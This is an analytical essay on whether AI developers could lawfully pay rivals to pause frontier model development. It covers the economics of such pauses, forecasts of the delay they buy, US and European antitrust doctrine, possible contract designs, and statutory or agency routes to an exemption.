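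In the example with two companies, suppose the leader earns its 70 after spending 40 a quarter developing its next model, and the rival earns its 20 after spending 15. If both stop development and keep selling their current models, their sales should stay about the same for a while. The leader would then earn 110 and the rival 35. Both would be better off even if neither paid the other, although customers would have to wait for better models.

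Two AI developers might fail to agree to a pause, because each could do better by secretly continuing while the other paused. A payment doesn't solve this problem unless someone can check that both have stopped.

A payment is more useful when the two companies have different amounts to lose. Suppose that by pausing, the rival would give up the extra 30 in profit it expects from its next model and save 15 in research spending, leaving it 15 worse off. The leader would save 40. If the leader pays the rival 25, the leader comes out 15 ahead and the rival 10 ahead. Here the money comes from research spending that both companies avoid, whereas in the earlier example it came from the customers the leader gained.

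The savings may be smaller in practice. Anthropic would presumably still have to pay for the chips and cloud services it has promised to buy from Google. If the leader in the example could save only 10 of its 40, it couldn't afford the 15 that the rival needs. But a paused developer can use its research chips to serve more customers. In Gan's model, too, a rule that slows all the labs frees computing power to serve customers.

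The danger itself may be enough to make both companies slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, they may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one company would do better by slowing down. Slowing down is harder to sustain when a company can hide its progress, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

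In this model, a payment would matter most when the risk is too small to make the companies hold back without one but still large for the public. The companies consider their own lost profits but not the harm to the public. They may then agree to a paid pause because it is profitable, and the public may be safer. But they would have little reason to choose the length or terms that best protect the public.

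### How little time one company's delay may buy

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted more time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026).

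Anthropic's unpaid delay gives some idea of what a payer might get. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect. They also favour a much stronger slowdown, including an early pause in AI research, so they may be inclined to see this delay as inadequate.

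On these figures, delaying pretraining by two to three weeks gains one day. If the same ratio held for a full quarter, a leader that paid its rival 25 to pause for that long would gain about four to six days. This estimate is rough because the effect of a pause may not grow in proportion to its length.

Counting days also leaves out the work Anthropic does during the delay. Six weeks spent improving security could prevent a theft of the model even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. A paid pause could have the same benefit if the contract required the paused developer to move its staff to safety work.

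Restricting how developers use their new models may gain more time than delaying the training of one. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A developer that wanted to delay a rival by months would therefore have to pay it to stop much of its research, and the rival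 would charge far more for that than for postponing one training run.

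## How antitrust law would judge a paid AI pause

A developer that pays a rival to stop its research has made an agreement with a competitor, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies. A US court would first decide whether the companies had agreed on anything, and then whether to condemn the agreement per se or examine it under the rule of reason. The companies' reasons for pausing would count only under the rule of reason, and even then the court might refuse to consider safety.

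### Whether there is an agreement

AI developers already face a lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement, although the alleged deal involves no payment. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and they argue that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

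The plaintiffs allege that the offer was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay Dario Amodei published on September 12. In it, Amodei called on frontier developers in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis all agreed in responses that day, which the plaintiffs treat as acceptance. They also trace the coordination to the statement that AI company employees signed in July.

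*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. The plaintiffs argue that his request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent.

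The complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. Their absence doesn't defeat the complaint, because an agreement can be illegal even if the companies make it in public and never write it down. But under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible. Alleging that the companies behaved similarly is not enough if each might have chosen to do so independently.

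Public statements can help meet that standard. In 2016 a federal judge let passengers pursue a claim that four large US airlines had agreed to limit the number of seats they offered. The passengers relied partly on executives' public remarks about "capacity discipline", but they also alleged that the airlines had actually held back seats. The Buist plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could show that the developers had slowed down in similar ways.

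The four companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing. They could argue that praising an essay is different from promising to delay a model. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, which sounds more like a proposal than a deal. He also wrote that pacing means taking adequate time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training. Asking for a waiver could also support their defence, because a cautious company would do so before agreeing to anything.

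Other statements help the plaintiffs. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a plaintiff could present that as the benefit a cartel offers its members. Lehane's remark might also be damaging if the companies were agreeing when to release their next models, rather than comparing the results of safety tests.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to a private agreement, which they call a "shortcut." Under their theory, Anthropic could lawfully postpone training its next model, as it did in November, if it decided alone.

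The plaintiffs would also have to prove that they lost something. If a $20 monthly subscription would have been worth $21 with faster progress, each subscriber lost $12 a year, and federal law would triple the damages. To prove that loss, the plaintiffs would have to show what models the companies would otherwise have released, much as drug buyers have to show when a generic would otherwise have launched.

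A signed contract for a paid pause would settle most of the dispute over whether the companies had agreed, because it would name the parties, the price and the work the rival must stop. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

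The leader could not avoid this by publishing a standing offer to pay any developer that pauses, because a rival that stopped work and took the money would have accepted the offer. If the companies hid the payment in the price of computing power, plaintiffs would need circumstantial evidence like that used by the Amitiza buyers against Takeda.

### What carries over from Actavis

A developer defending a paid pause would probably cite Actavis, in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to Solvay's payments to rivals that agreed to wait. But Solvay had a patent that might have entitled it to keep those rivals out, while an AI developer ordinarily has no right to stop a competitor from training a model. We therefore need to check whether each of Justice Breyer's reasons for applying the rule of reason also holds for a paid pause. No court has ruled on a paid AI pause, so the results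 are inferences from Actavis.

Breyer's concern about harm to competition applies more strongly without a patent. In the ten-year drug example, paying the generic to stay out for the full term deprived buyers of the five years of competition they could expect from litigation. A rival AI developer is free to compete from the first day, so it is like a generic challenging a patent that is certain to fail. With no patent and no legal costs to save, the brand in that example would pay $60 million only if it got at least a year of delay in return. A drug settlement can let a generic in before the patent expires, but a pause can't give buyers earlier competition because the rival was already free to compete.

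Breyer accepted that a payment might be innocent if it covered saved legal costs or bought services at a fair price. If a paid pause doesn't settle a lawsuit, there are no legal costs to save. A developer could still pay for services, such as safety testing, and a court could compare the whole payment with what those services were worth.

His point about market power only partly applies here. A company that can't charge more than the competitive price still has little commercial reason to pay a rival to leave, but an AI developer might also pay because it fears a disaster. If several strong competitors remained, the pause might have little effect on prices. A plaintiff under the rule of reason would be wise to prove market power by ordinary means, such as the leader's share of sales and how easily its customers could switch.

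Breyer also thought that courts could judge a payment without a patent trial, because a large unexplained payment suggests a weak patent. An AI case is simpler in one respect, because there is no patent to try. But if the court accepted safety as a defence, it would have to decide how dangerous an unfinished model was and how far the pause reduced the danger. It could not infer this from the size of the payment, because a leader might also pay more if it expected the pause to help it keep more customers.

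Breyer's final reason was that drug companies can settle without a payment, by agreeing on an early entry date. AI companies have a better reply to this than the drug companies had, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful competitor. Anthropic made a similar point in the essay that Felstead discusses, writing that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the chance to deliberate. This explains why developers might need an agreement, but not why one of them should be paid to pause or why the one that pays should keep developing.

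The public interest in settling lawsuits persuaded the Eleventh Circuit, and Breyer took it seriously, but it is absent when nobody has sued. If two developers settled a genuine dispute, such as one over stolen trade secrets, with a payment and a pause, Actavis would be a closer precedent. But the owner of a trade secret can generally stop a rival only from using the secret or what the rival gained from it. A settlement that halted all of the rival's advanced training would probably go beyond anything the owner could have won in court, so it might fail even the lenient scope-of-the-patent test that the Supreme Court rejected.

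### The case for per se condemnation

A paid AI pause therefore lacks most of what made reverse payments hard to classify. It is a company paying a competitor not to compete, which the Supreme Court held unlawful on its face in Palmer, a case about bar exam courses in Georgia. The Sixth Circuit went further in Cardizem, applying the per se rule even though the brand-name drug maker had a patent, because the payment did not settle the patent lawsuit.

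Felstead identifies the same danger for a different reason. A coordinated pause is formally an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, and agreements to limit output are a classic example of what Section 1 forbids. Felstead was writing about pauses without payment. A payment adds evidence that the rival would have kept competing, since otherwise the leader would not have needed to pay.

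The Supreme Court has also condemned companies for buying supply that would have competed with their own. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), large oil companies bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners to stop it from pushing prices down. They argued that they were preventing ruinous competition. The Court held the scheme per se illegal and refused to consider that defense.

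Developers might answer that AI is too new and unusual for judges to condemn an agreement without studying it. Doctors in Arizona made a similar argument to defend an agreement on maximum fees. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court replied that the per se rule against price fixing applies to every industry, including ones judges know little about.

Settled law bars competitors from dividing a market or cutting output merely to raise prices, and good intentions don't save such agreements. A bare contract paying a rival to stop very likely belongs in the same category, though this is an inference. If a court agreed, plaintiffs would not need to prove market power or higher prices across the market, though private plaintiffs would still have to prove their own losses. The Justice Department could also bring criminal charges, which carry up to ten years in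 prison for individuals, but it might hesitate if the companies had acted openly and from a sincere fear of disaster.

The result would likely be similar under European law. Since the Irish beef case, paying companies to leave a market can be a restriction by object even when the companies have a legitimate aim, so developers would probably have to rely on the exemption.

### The case for the rule of reason

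The per se rule does not cover every agreement that limits output. Felstead supports the point about output limits with a passage from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about restrictions on televised college football. But the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because sports teams can't offer a league without agreeing on some things. The colleges still lost, because their broadcast limits reduced choice and raised prices without good reason. Developers that escaped the per se rule could likewise lose under the rule of reason.

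The Court also chose the rule of reason in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), although thousands of composers had pooled their songs and charged a common fee. Their blanket licence let a broadcaster use any of the songs immediately, which no composer could have offered alone. Developers would need to show that they were also producing something together, and that the pause was an ancillary restraint, meaning one reasonably needed for that joint project.

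Suppose two developers each assign 100 researchers to a six-month project on controlling advanced models, and give each other access to models they have not released. Either could use what it learned to build its next model faster. If both promised not to start training a larger model until the project ended, each would be more willing to share, just as a buyer is more willing to buy a barber's shop if she promises not to open another one nearby.

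A court would compare the promise to stop training with narrower promises. If the developers could keep the shared information away from the teams that train new models, they would not need to stop training. A two-year pause for a six-month project would be very hard to defend. So would a payment to a third developer that stopped training but contributed no researchers, because its pause would not help the joint work.

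Another possible defence is that an outside evaluator, not a competitor, decides when a developer must pause. In one version of Alaga and Schuett's plan, each developer signs its own contract with a common auditor. Felstead considers this arrangement more defensible than a direct agreement between developers, but notes that one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

The legal risk may depend on which models must be paused when one fails a test. If a developer stops work only on its own failed model, the arrangement resembles ordinary safety certification. If three competitors must also stop because a fourth company's model failed, they have limited their output together, even though each signed only with the auditor. A court could treat the separate contracts as a single agreement among the developers if each had signed only because the others were doing so.

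Compensation would complicate the evaluator's job. If the leader has to pay whenever its rival's model fails, the rival earns money by failing and has less reason to fix the problem quickly. The leader also gains if the pause is worth more to it than the payment. Neither company would then have a commercial reason to challenge a mistaken or overcautious result.

Courts know that competitors can misuse safety standards. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring and its allies recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote an influential fire safety code and vote against allowing plastic pipes. The proposal to allow them failed by four votes. The Supreme Court held that the company was not immune from antitrust law. But it recognised that private safety standards can benefit buyers when the process prevents companies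 with an economic interest from biasing the result.

An evaluator that developers neither own nor control would have a better chance of meeting that condition. It would also help if the evaluator published its tests in advance and applied the same threshold to every company, including the one that pays. These features would strengthen the case for applying the rule of reason, but they would not guarantee that a court would apply it.

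Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation on safety the existing rules allow. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield looked for ways to reconcile competition law with cooperation meant to make AI development safer, including the promise in OpenAI's charter. More recently, the law firm partner Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

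The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed antitrust experts about agreements between competitors to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, and one thought the rule of reason could handle the cooperation that is now needed. But the same expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. None of the published answers discussed a payment between the companies. A payment would make it harder for a court to see the pause as ordinary safety cooperation.

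### Whether safety can justify the pause

Even under the rule of reason, developers might be unable to use safety as a defence. The main obstacle is the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that price competition would push engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

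The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. Justice John Paul Stevens called it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and a company cannot argue otherwise under the rule of reason. Stevens added that making exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

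A developer that says competition forces it to neglect safety is making almost the same argument as the engineers, and being sincere would not help it. According to Stan, the Buist plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and under Professional Engineers they do not need to.

Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. A customer can replace a careless accountant, but someone who has never used an AI model can't protect themselves by choosing a safer one. Competition for customers therefore may not discourage developers from taking risks with other people's lives.

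But the engineers' case also involved outsiders. A collapsing bridge can kill people who had no part in choosing the engineer, and the Court knew that engineers often work on projects that affect public safety. The better distinction is the scale of the possible harm. An engineer who builds a dangerous bridge can be sued or lose the licence to practise, which encourages care. If an AI disaster destroyed the developer along with much of the economy, nobody could collect damages from it. Developers therefore have too little reason to consider the worst outcomes when deciding how much risk to take.

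That is a good argument for limiting the race, but it doesn't show that competitors who profit from a pause should set the limits. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to weigh competitive harm against safety, and that *Professional Engineers* arguably bars them from doing so. The expert also feared that if officials accepted one outside benefit as an excuse, they would have to consider many others.

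Courts have occasionally been more flexible. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defended an agreement with the Ivy League universities not to outbid one another for students with larger scholarships. The universities said that this let them spend their limited aid on students who needed it. The Third Circuit told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement had opened the universities to more students. A developer could cite the case to show that judges have taken a social benefit seriously, but that benefit also gave the universities' own customers more choice.

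In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that college sports deserve special treatment under antitrust law because of their educational aims. It noted that it had regularly refused leniency to defendants who said their restraints served important social goals, and said that such requests belong in Congress. Developers would therefore have to persuade a court to make an exception that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to make. The size of the danger might persuade a judge to make one, but no existing rule requires it.

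A developer would do better to argue that safety is something customers want to buy. Suppose a bank is choosing an AI agent to manage its accounts and can't tell which ones might break into other companies' systems. A common test with published results would help the bank choose, and developers would then have more reason to compete on safety. A developer could make this argument under *Professional Engineers*, because Stevens accepted there that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition.

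The argument supports the test better than it supports the pause. The bank benefits from knowing which agent failed, but not from having fewer developers to choose from. It might benefit from a short delay while a developer repairs a dangerous product, if it would otherwise have unknowingly bought the faulty product. It gains nothing from a promise to also stop developing safe products, or from a payment that encourages that promise.

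Another argument is that an AI disaster would destroy competition itself, so a pause preserves it for later. This fits the Sherman Act better because it treats competition as good. But a court would have to compare an immediate loss of competition with an uncertain disaster, using forecasts that experts dispute. Any industry could also claim that its rivals would ruin one another, as the oil companies did in Socony-Vacuum. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This suggests that they do not want to depend on any of these defences.

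### Three ways to design the contract

The outcome would depend heavily on who pauses and what the money buys. The table lists the closest settled rule for each of three designs and predicts how a US court would apply it.

| Design | Settled rule | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The leader pays and keeps developing | Competitors may not divide a market | Per se illegal |
| Both pause and one is compensated | Competitors may not make a naked agreement to limit output | Probably per se illegal, with a better chance of the rule of reason if an independent evaluator controls the pause |
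| The leader buys safety work and the rival's training slows as a result | Competitors may buy services from each other for a fair price | Rule of reason, and probably lawful if the price is fair and the rival does not promise to stop |

A leader that pays and keeps developing has the weakest case. In the earlier example, the deal was profitable even if the rival's work posed no danger. The leader could say that the rival was unusually reckless, but it would then have to explain why a competitor should judge that, and why its own work was safe enough to continue. Outside tests of both companies' models would help answer the second question, but one competitor would still have paid another to leave the market.

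If both developers pause, they look more sincere, because the leader also gives something up. But this can do more harm to competition, because customers lose improvements from two companies instead of one. Both companies also save on development costs, as in the earlier example. A plaintiff could describe the pause as an agreement to save money by not improving their products, much as the European Commission described the carmakers' agreement on exhaust cleaning.

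The developers could reduce the risk by keeping the pause short, tying it to a specific danger, and letting an evaluator end it as soon as the danger has passed. Each should continue to set its own prices and sell its existing models. The payment should cover only costs the pause causes, such as the wages of staff who can't be reassigned. If the payment replaces the profits the rival would have earned by competing, as it does in the example, the court has reason to think the rival is sharing the gains from reduced competition.

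Paying for safety work is the most promising design. Suppose the leader pays its rival 30 to assign a team of researchers to test the leader's systems for three months. The work is worth 28 at market rates, and the rival postpones a training run because the team is busy. The contract leaves the rival free to hire more people and go ahead with the run. A court may find that the companies agreed only on the testing and that the rival chose on its own to postpone the run.

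If the work were worth only 10, the remaining 20 would equal the quarterly profit the rival gives up by stopping. That would be strong evidence that the testing was a pretext. Judge Thrash sent the AndroGel case to trial partly because the companies seemed to have set some payments before choosing the services. AI developers should therefore define the safety work first, ask someone independent to value it, and keep records showing that the results were useful.

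This design doesn't guarantee a pause. A rival with plenty of money could complete the testing and still start its training run on time. The leader could require the rival to promise not to train during the project, but that would make the contract look more like a payment to stop competing, and the leader would have to show that the testing requires this promise.

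## Legal routes to a compensated pause

Developers could ask the government for permission before signing a paid pause, instead of defending it in court afterwards. The antitrust agencies can tell a company in advance whether they would object to a deal. Existing laws also protect some cooperation between competitors, and Congress could pass a new one.

| Route | Who must act | Protection | Payment between rivals | Still exposed to |
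|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | The Justice Department or the FTC | That agency says it doesn't plan to sue | Possible, but approval is unlikely | Private buyers, states, foreign authorities |
| New guidelines on competitor collaboration | Both agencies | A published account of what they will challenge | Only if the guidelines accept it | Private buyers, states, foreign authorities |
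| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The companies, by notifying both agencies | Rule of reason and no treble damages | For joint research, but not for a pause | Lawsuits for actual losses, foreign authorities |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The President or a delegate, and the Attorney General | A defence to federal and state antitrust claims | Yes, if the approved agreement includes it | Foreign authorities |
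| A statute ordering the pause | Congress | No private agreement to challenge | Yes, if the statute provides for it | Lawsuits over side deals, some foreign claims |
| A statute authorizing the pause | Congress | An exemption from antitrust law | Yes, if the statute says so | Foreign authorities, and states unless the statute overrides their laws |

### Asking the agencies first

A company can describe a planned deal to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The department can change its mind later, but according to its regulation on these letters, it has never brought criminal charges against a company that disclosed everything and was told the department had no plan to sue.

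An FTC advisory opinion gives slightly firmer protection. If the full Commission approves a plan and later withdraws its approval, it won't take action against a company that disclosed the facts, relied on the advice in good faith and stopped promptly when told to.

Neither document prevents anyone else from suing. Felstead points out that a lab's lawyers must also think about treble damages, class actions, and state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement decisions. The Justice Department normally publishes the request and its reply, so possible plaintiffs could read a description of the deal.

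The department would probably not approve a deal in which the leader pays its rival to stop while continuing its own development, because that looks like conduct it usually prosecutes. Developers would have a better chance with a contract for safety testing at a fair price.

The two agencies could also publish general guidelines, like those they had from 2000 until December 2024, when they withdrew them as outdated. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. The old guidelines described "safety zones" for deals the agencies would normally leave alone. One covered companies with no more than 20% of the market between them, and another covered research if at least three independent competitors could do similar work. Neither applied to agreements that are per se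 illegal.

In 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance on collaborations between competitors. Several commenters asked the agencies to protect safety work by AI labs. Felstead wants the guidance to describe when a pause could come under the rule of reason. Such guidance would help labs in dealing with the agencies, and its reasoning might persuade a judge, but a court could still hold a paid pause per se illegal.

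### Protection for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act bars courts from treating joint research as per se illegal under federal or state antitrust law. If the companies notify both agencies within 90 days of signing, anyone who later sues them can recover only actual losses, not treble damages.

Two developers could use the Act for a joint project on controlling advanced models, and one could pay the other for its share of the work. But the Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. It also excludes promises that limit a participant's other research, unless they are reasonably needed to protect confidential information the participants have shared. A developer might be able to justify a short delay in training on that ground, but it could hardly justify paying a rival that shares nothing.

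Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The process would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review. Moving pauses to the rule of reason would not be enough, because *Professional Engineers* may prevent a court from counting safety as a benefit under that rule. Congress would also have to state that safety counts and specify whether the companies may pay each other.

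Felstead's other model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. A similar law for AI would let a developer tell its rivals that a model had failed a test, and why. Each could then decide for itself whether to stop. The law would not exempt a promise to stop or a payment for that promise.

### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

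Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers the broadest antitrust protection available without a new law. If the President finds a possible direct threat to national defence, the government can invite companies to draw up a voluntary agreement. Companies that follow the approved terms have a defence to civil and criminal antitrust claims, including claims under similar state laws, but they must prove they met the conditions.

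When Congress renewed the Act in 2018, it set most of the Act's powers to expire in September 2025 but exempted section 708. That section therefore doesn't need renewal to stay in force.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, to put into effect an agreement that let competing manufacturers and distributors coordinate supplies of medical equipment. That agreement was meant to get more equipment to hospitals, whereas a pause would hold a product back. But the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which an AI model able to attack the internet could plausibly threaten.

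The official sponsoring a pause would have to certify that the agreement was necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chair, would then have to find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. A payment would make this finding harder, because the Attorney General would have to ask whether the rival would pause for less money or none, and why the leader should keep developing. An agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it, but that is long enough for most proposed pauses.

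Section 708 doesn't mention payments between competitors, so the companies would be safest if the approved text stated the amount and purpose of any payment. A payment they added privately would fall outside the defence. They would also need the President's support. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Donald Trump promised in September 2026 never to "stifle" the growth of AI, and that he has described it as a race with China that has no second place.

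### A law that orders or authorizes the pause

If Congress ordered developers to stop when their models reached certain dangerous capabilities, the antitrust problem would largely disappear. As Felstead explains, companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring with each other. Congress could also decide whether to compensate them, and could raise the money by taxing the developers that benefit.

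A law that permits a pause without requiring one leaves the decision to the companies, so it would have to exempt their agreement from the Sherman Act. Unless the law also overrode state antitrust laws, state attorneys general might still sue. To protect customers, Congress could limit the payment to costs the pause causes, require an independent evaluator, and make the exemption expire on a fixed date.

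In November 2026 Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing the frontier. None is about compensation. He called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. If the law itself set the speed limits, developers could slow down together without making an agreement with each other.

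Congress could also cap the total computing power that developers may use for training and let them trade their shares. A developer could then lawfully pay a rival for its share, much as power plants have bought each other's permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Antitrust law should still apply to the trading, because the leading developer might try to buy every share.

A state might try to authorize a pause. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not prohibit a California programme that kept raisins off the market to support their price. Later cases require the state to adopt a clear policy of replacing competition and to actively supervise the companies. Many leading AI developers are based in California, but its approval would not bind other states. A pause with nationwide effects could also face a constitutional challenge like the one that narrowed California's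 pay-for-delay law.

No US law can exempt a company from European competition law. Developers obeying a US order could argue in Europe that they had no choice. That argument would be weaker if US law had merely allowed the pause, since they would have chosen to make the agreement.

### How fishermen paid others to leave

Congress has let companies pay for their competitors to leave an industry. By 2000 too many boats were trawling for groundfish, such as sole and rockfish, off Washington, Oregon and California. Fish stocks had fallen, regulators had cut the permitted catch, and the Commerce Department had declared the fishery a disaster. Many owners could no longer make a living, but each had reason to stay in case the others left.

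In 2003 Congress funded a fishing buyback run by the National Marine Fisheries Service, part of the Commerce Department. Boat owners each named a price for giving up their permits and their boat's right to fish. The agency first accepted the offers with the lowest prices relative to the value of each boat's past catch.

It bought out 91 boats for about $45.7 million, or roughly $500,000 each. Taxpayers paid $10 million, and the government lent the other $35.7 million to the fishermen who stayed, to be repaid over 30 years. At the loan's interest rate of about 7%, equal yearly payments would be around $2.9 million.

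Some of the departing boats had also caught crab and shrimp, so fishermen in those fisheries had to help repay the loan. The groundfish trawlers owed $28.4 million of it. Before the agency completed the deal, the permit holders who would be paying the fee approved it by a large majority in a referendum. Fish buyers deduct the fee from what they pay for each catch and pass it to the government. The law caps the fee at 5% of the catch's value.

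The Irish beef processors also planned to charge the companies that stayed and compensate those that left, but they ran the plan themselves and no statute authorized it. In the fishing buyback, Congress approved the plan, and a federal agency chose which offers to accept, paid the owners and set the fee. The fishermen could make offers and vote, but they had no contract with each other to leave the market. If they had secretly agreed on the prices to ask for their boats, the government's role would not have protected them.

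The buyback also did less harm to customers than a paid pause would. Regulators already limited how many fish the fleet could catch, so the remaining boats could catch much of what the retired boats would have caught. Nobody limits total AI development this way. If one developer stops and the others don't make up for it, customers lose new models.

The fishing fee was also the same percentage however much a boat caught, unlike the Irish levy, which discouraged growth. Congress could set a levy on AI developers the same way as the fishing fee, or as a fixed sum based on past revenue, which would not penalise growth at all.

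An auction would be difficult with only a few AI companies. The fisheries agency could reject a boat owner who asked too much and take the next offer. If only one developer is close to the leader, it can ask for almost as much as the leader would gain from its pause. In the earlier example, the rival would lose 20 a quarter by pausing and the leader would gain 30, so the rival could demand close to 30. An agency could instead set the price based on audited costs, and Congress could make the pause compulsory.

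A referendum would also protect the public less than it did in the fishing buyback. Hundreds of fishermen voted on the buyback, but if the leading AI developer were the only company paying, the vote would show only that this company liked the deal. The public would depend on the agency to judge whether the pause was worth having. The agency might struggle to do so, because most of the evidence about an unreleased model belongs to its developer.

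The government was also slow to collect the money. The boats had left by the end of 2003, but fishermen did not start paying the fee until September 2005, and interest built up in the meantime. A three-month AI pause would end long before a scheme like this started collecting. Congress would need to have the agency, the levy and the payment rules ready before the pause began.

### If the government pays

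The government could pay for the whole pause from taxes. It already pays farmers to stop growing crops on environmentally sensitive land, usually for 10 to 15 years. Each farmer signs a contract with the Agriculture Department, so competitors don't pay each other. AI developers could sign similar contracts with a federal agency, as long as they didn't first agree among themselves who would pause.

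If the public pays for a pause and only the rival stops, the leader gets the whole benefit of weaker competition without paying for it. In the example, taxpayers would pay the rival 20 a quarter, and the leader's earnings would still rise from 70 to 100. The public would also have fewer products to choose from. A levy of 20 on the leader would reimburse taxpayers and still leave the leader 10 better off.

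If both developers pause, the sums are smaller. In the version where both save on research, the rival ends up 15 worse off and the leader 40 better off. The government could order both to stop, then take 15 of the leader's savings to compensate the rival. This would have the same financial effect as a private payment, but a public body would decide whether the danger justified the pause and when it should end.

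Paying companies to stop could also encourage others to enter the field. Rasmusen showed that the prospect of a buyout can have this effect, and a government with a large budget might be a more tempting buyer than a competitor. The fishing buyback avoided this problem by paying only owners who already had permits and a record of catching fish. An AI scheme could similarly pay only for large training projects that had begun before the government announced the scheme. Otherwise a company might announce a risky project to be paid for cancelling it.

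### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

Three days after Amodei asked for a narrow waiver in his September essay, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he did not name Anthropic, and that he stressed that this was his personal opinion and that Trump would set AI policy.

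Ferguson is concerned that regulation would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, while the exemption would let existing ones stop competing with each other. Each measure makes the other more dangerous. If established developers slowed down and raised prices, a newcomer could ordinarily win their customers, but perhaps not if it first had to spend years meeting rules that only large companies can afford.

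That is a good objection to an unconditional exemption, but Congress could reduce the danger by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which small companies rarely build, and by keeping the ban on agreements about prices and customers. Ferguson's 2024 vote to keep the old guidelines suggests that he does not oppose all official guidance on cooperation.

The Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", Law360 reported, meaning that they wanted to protect themselves from competition. The exemption they sought was much broader than a waiver for conversations, which might let two developers discuss a dangerous model but would not let one pay the other to stop training.

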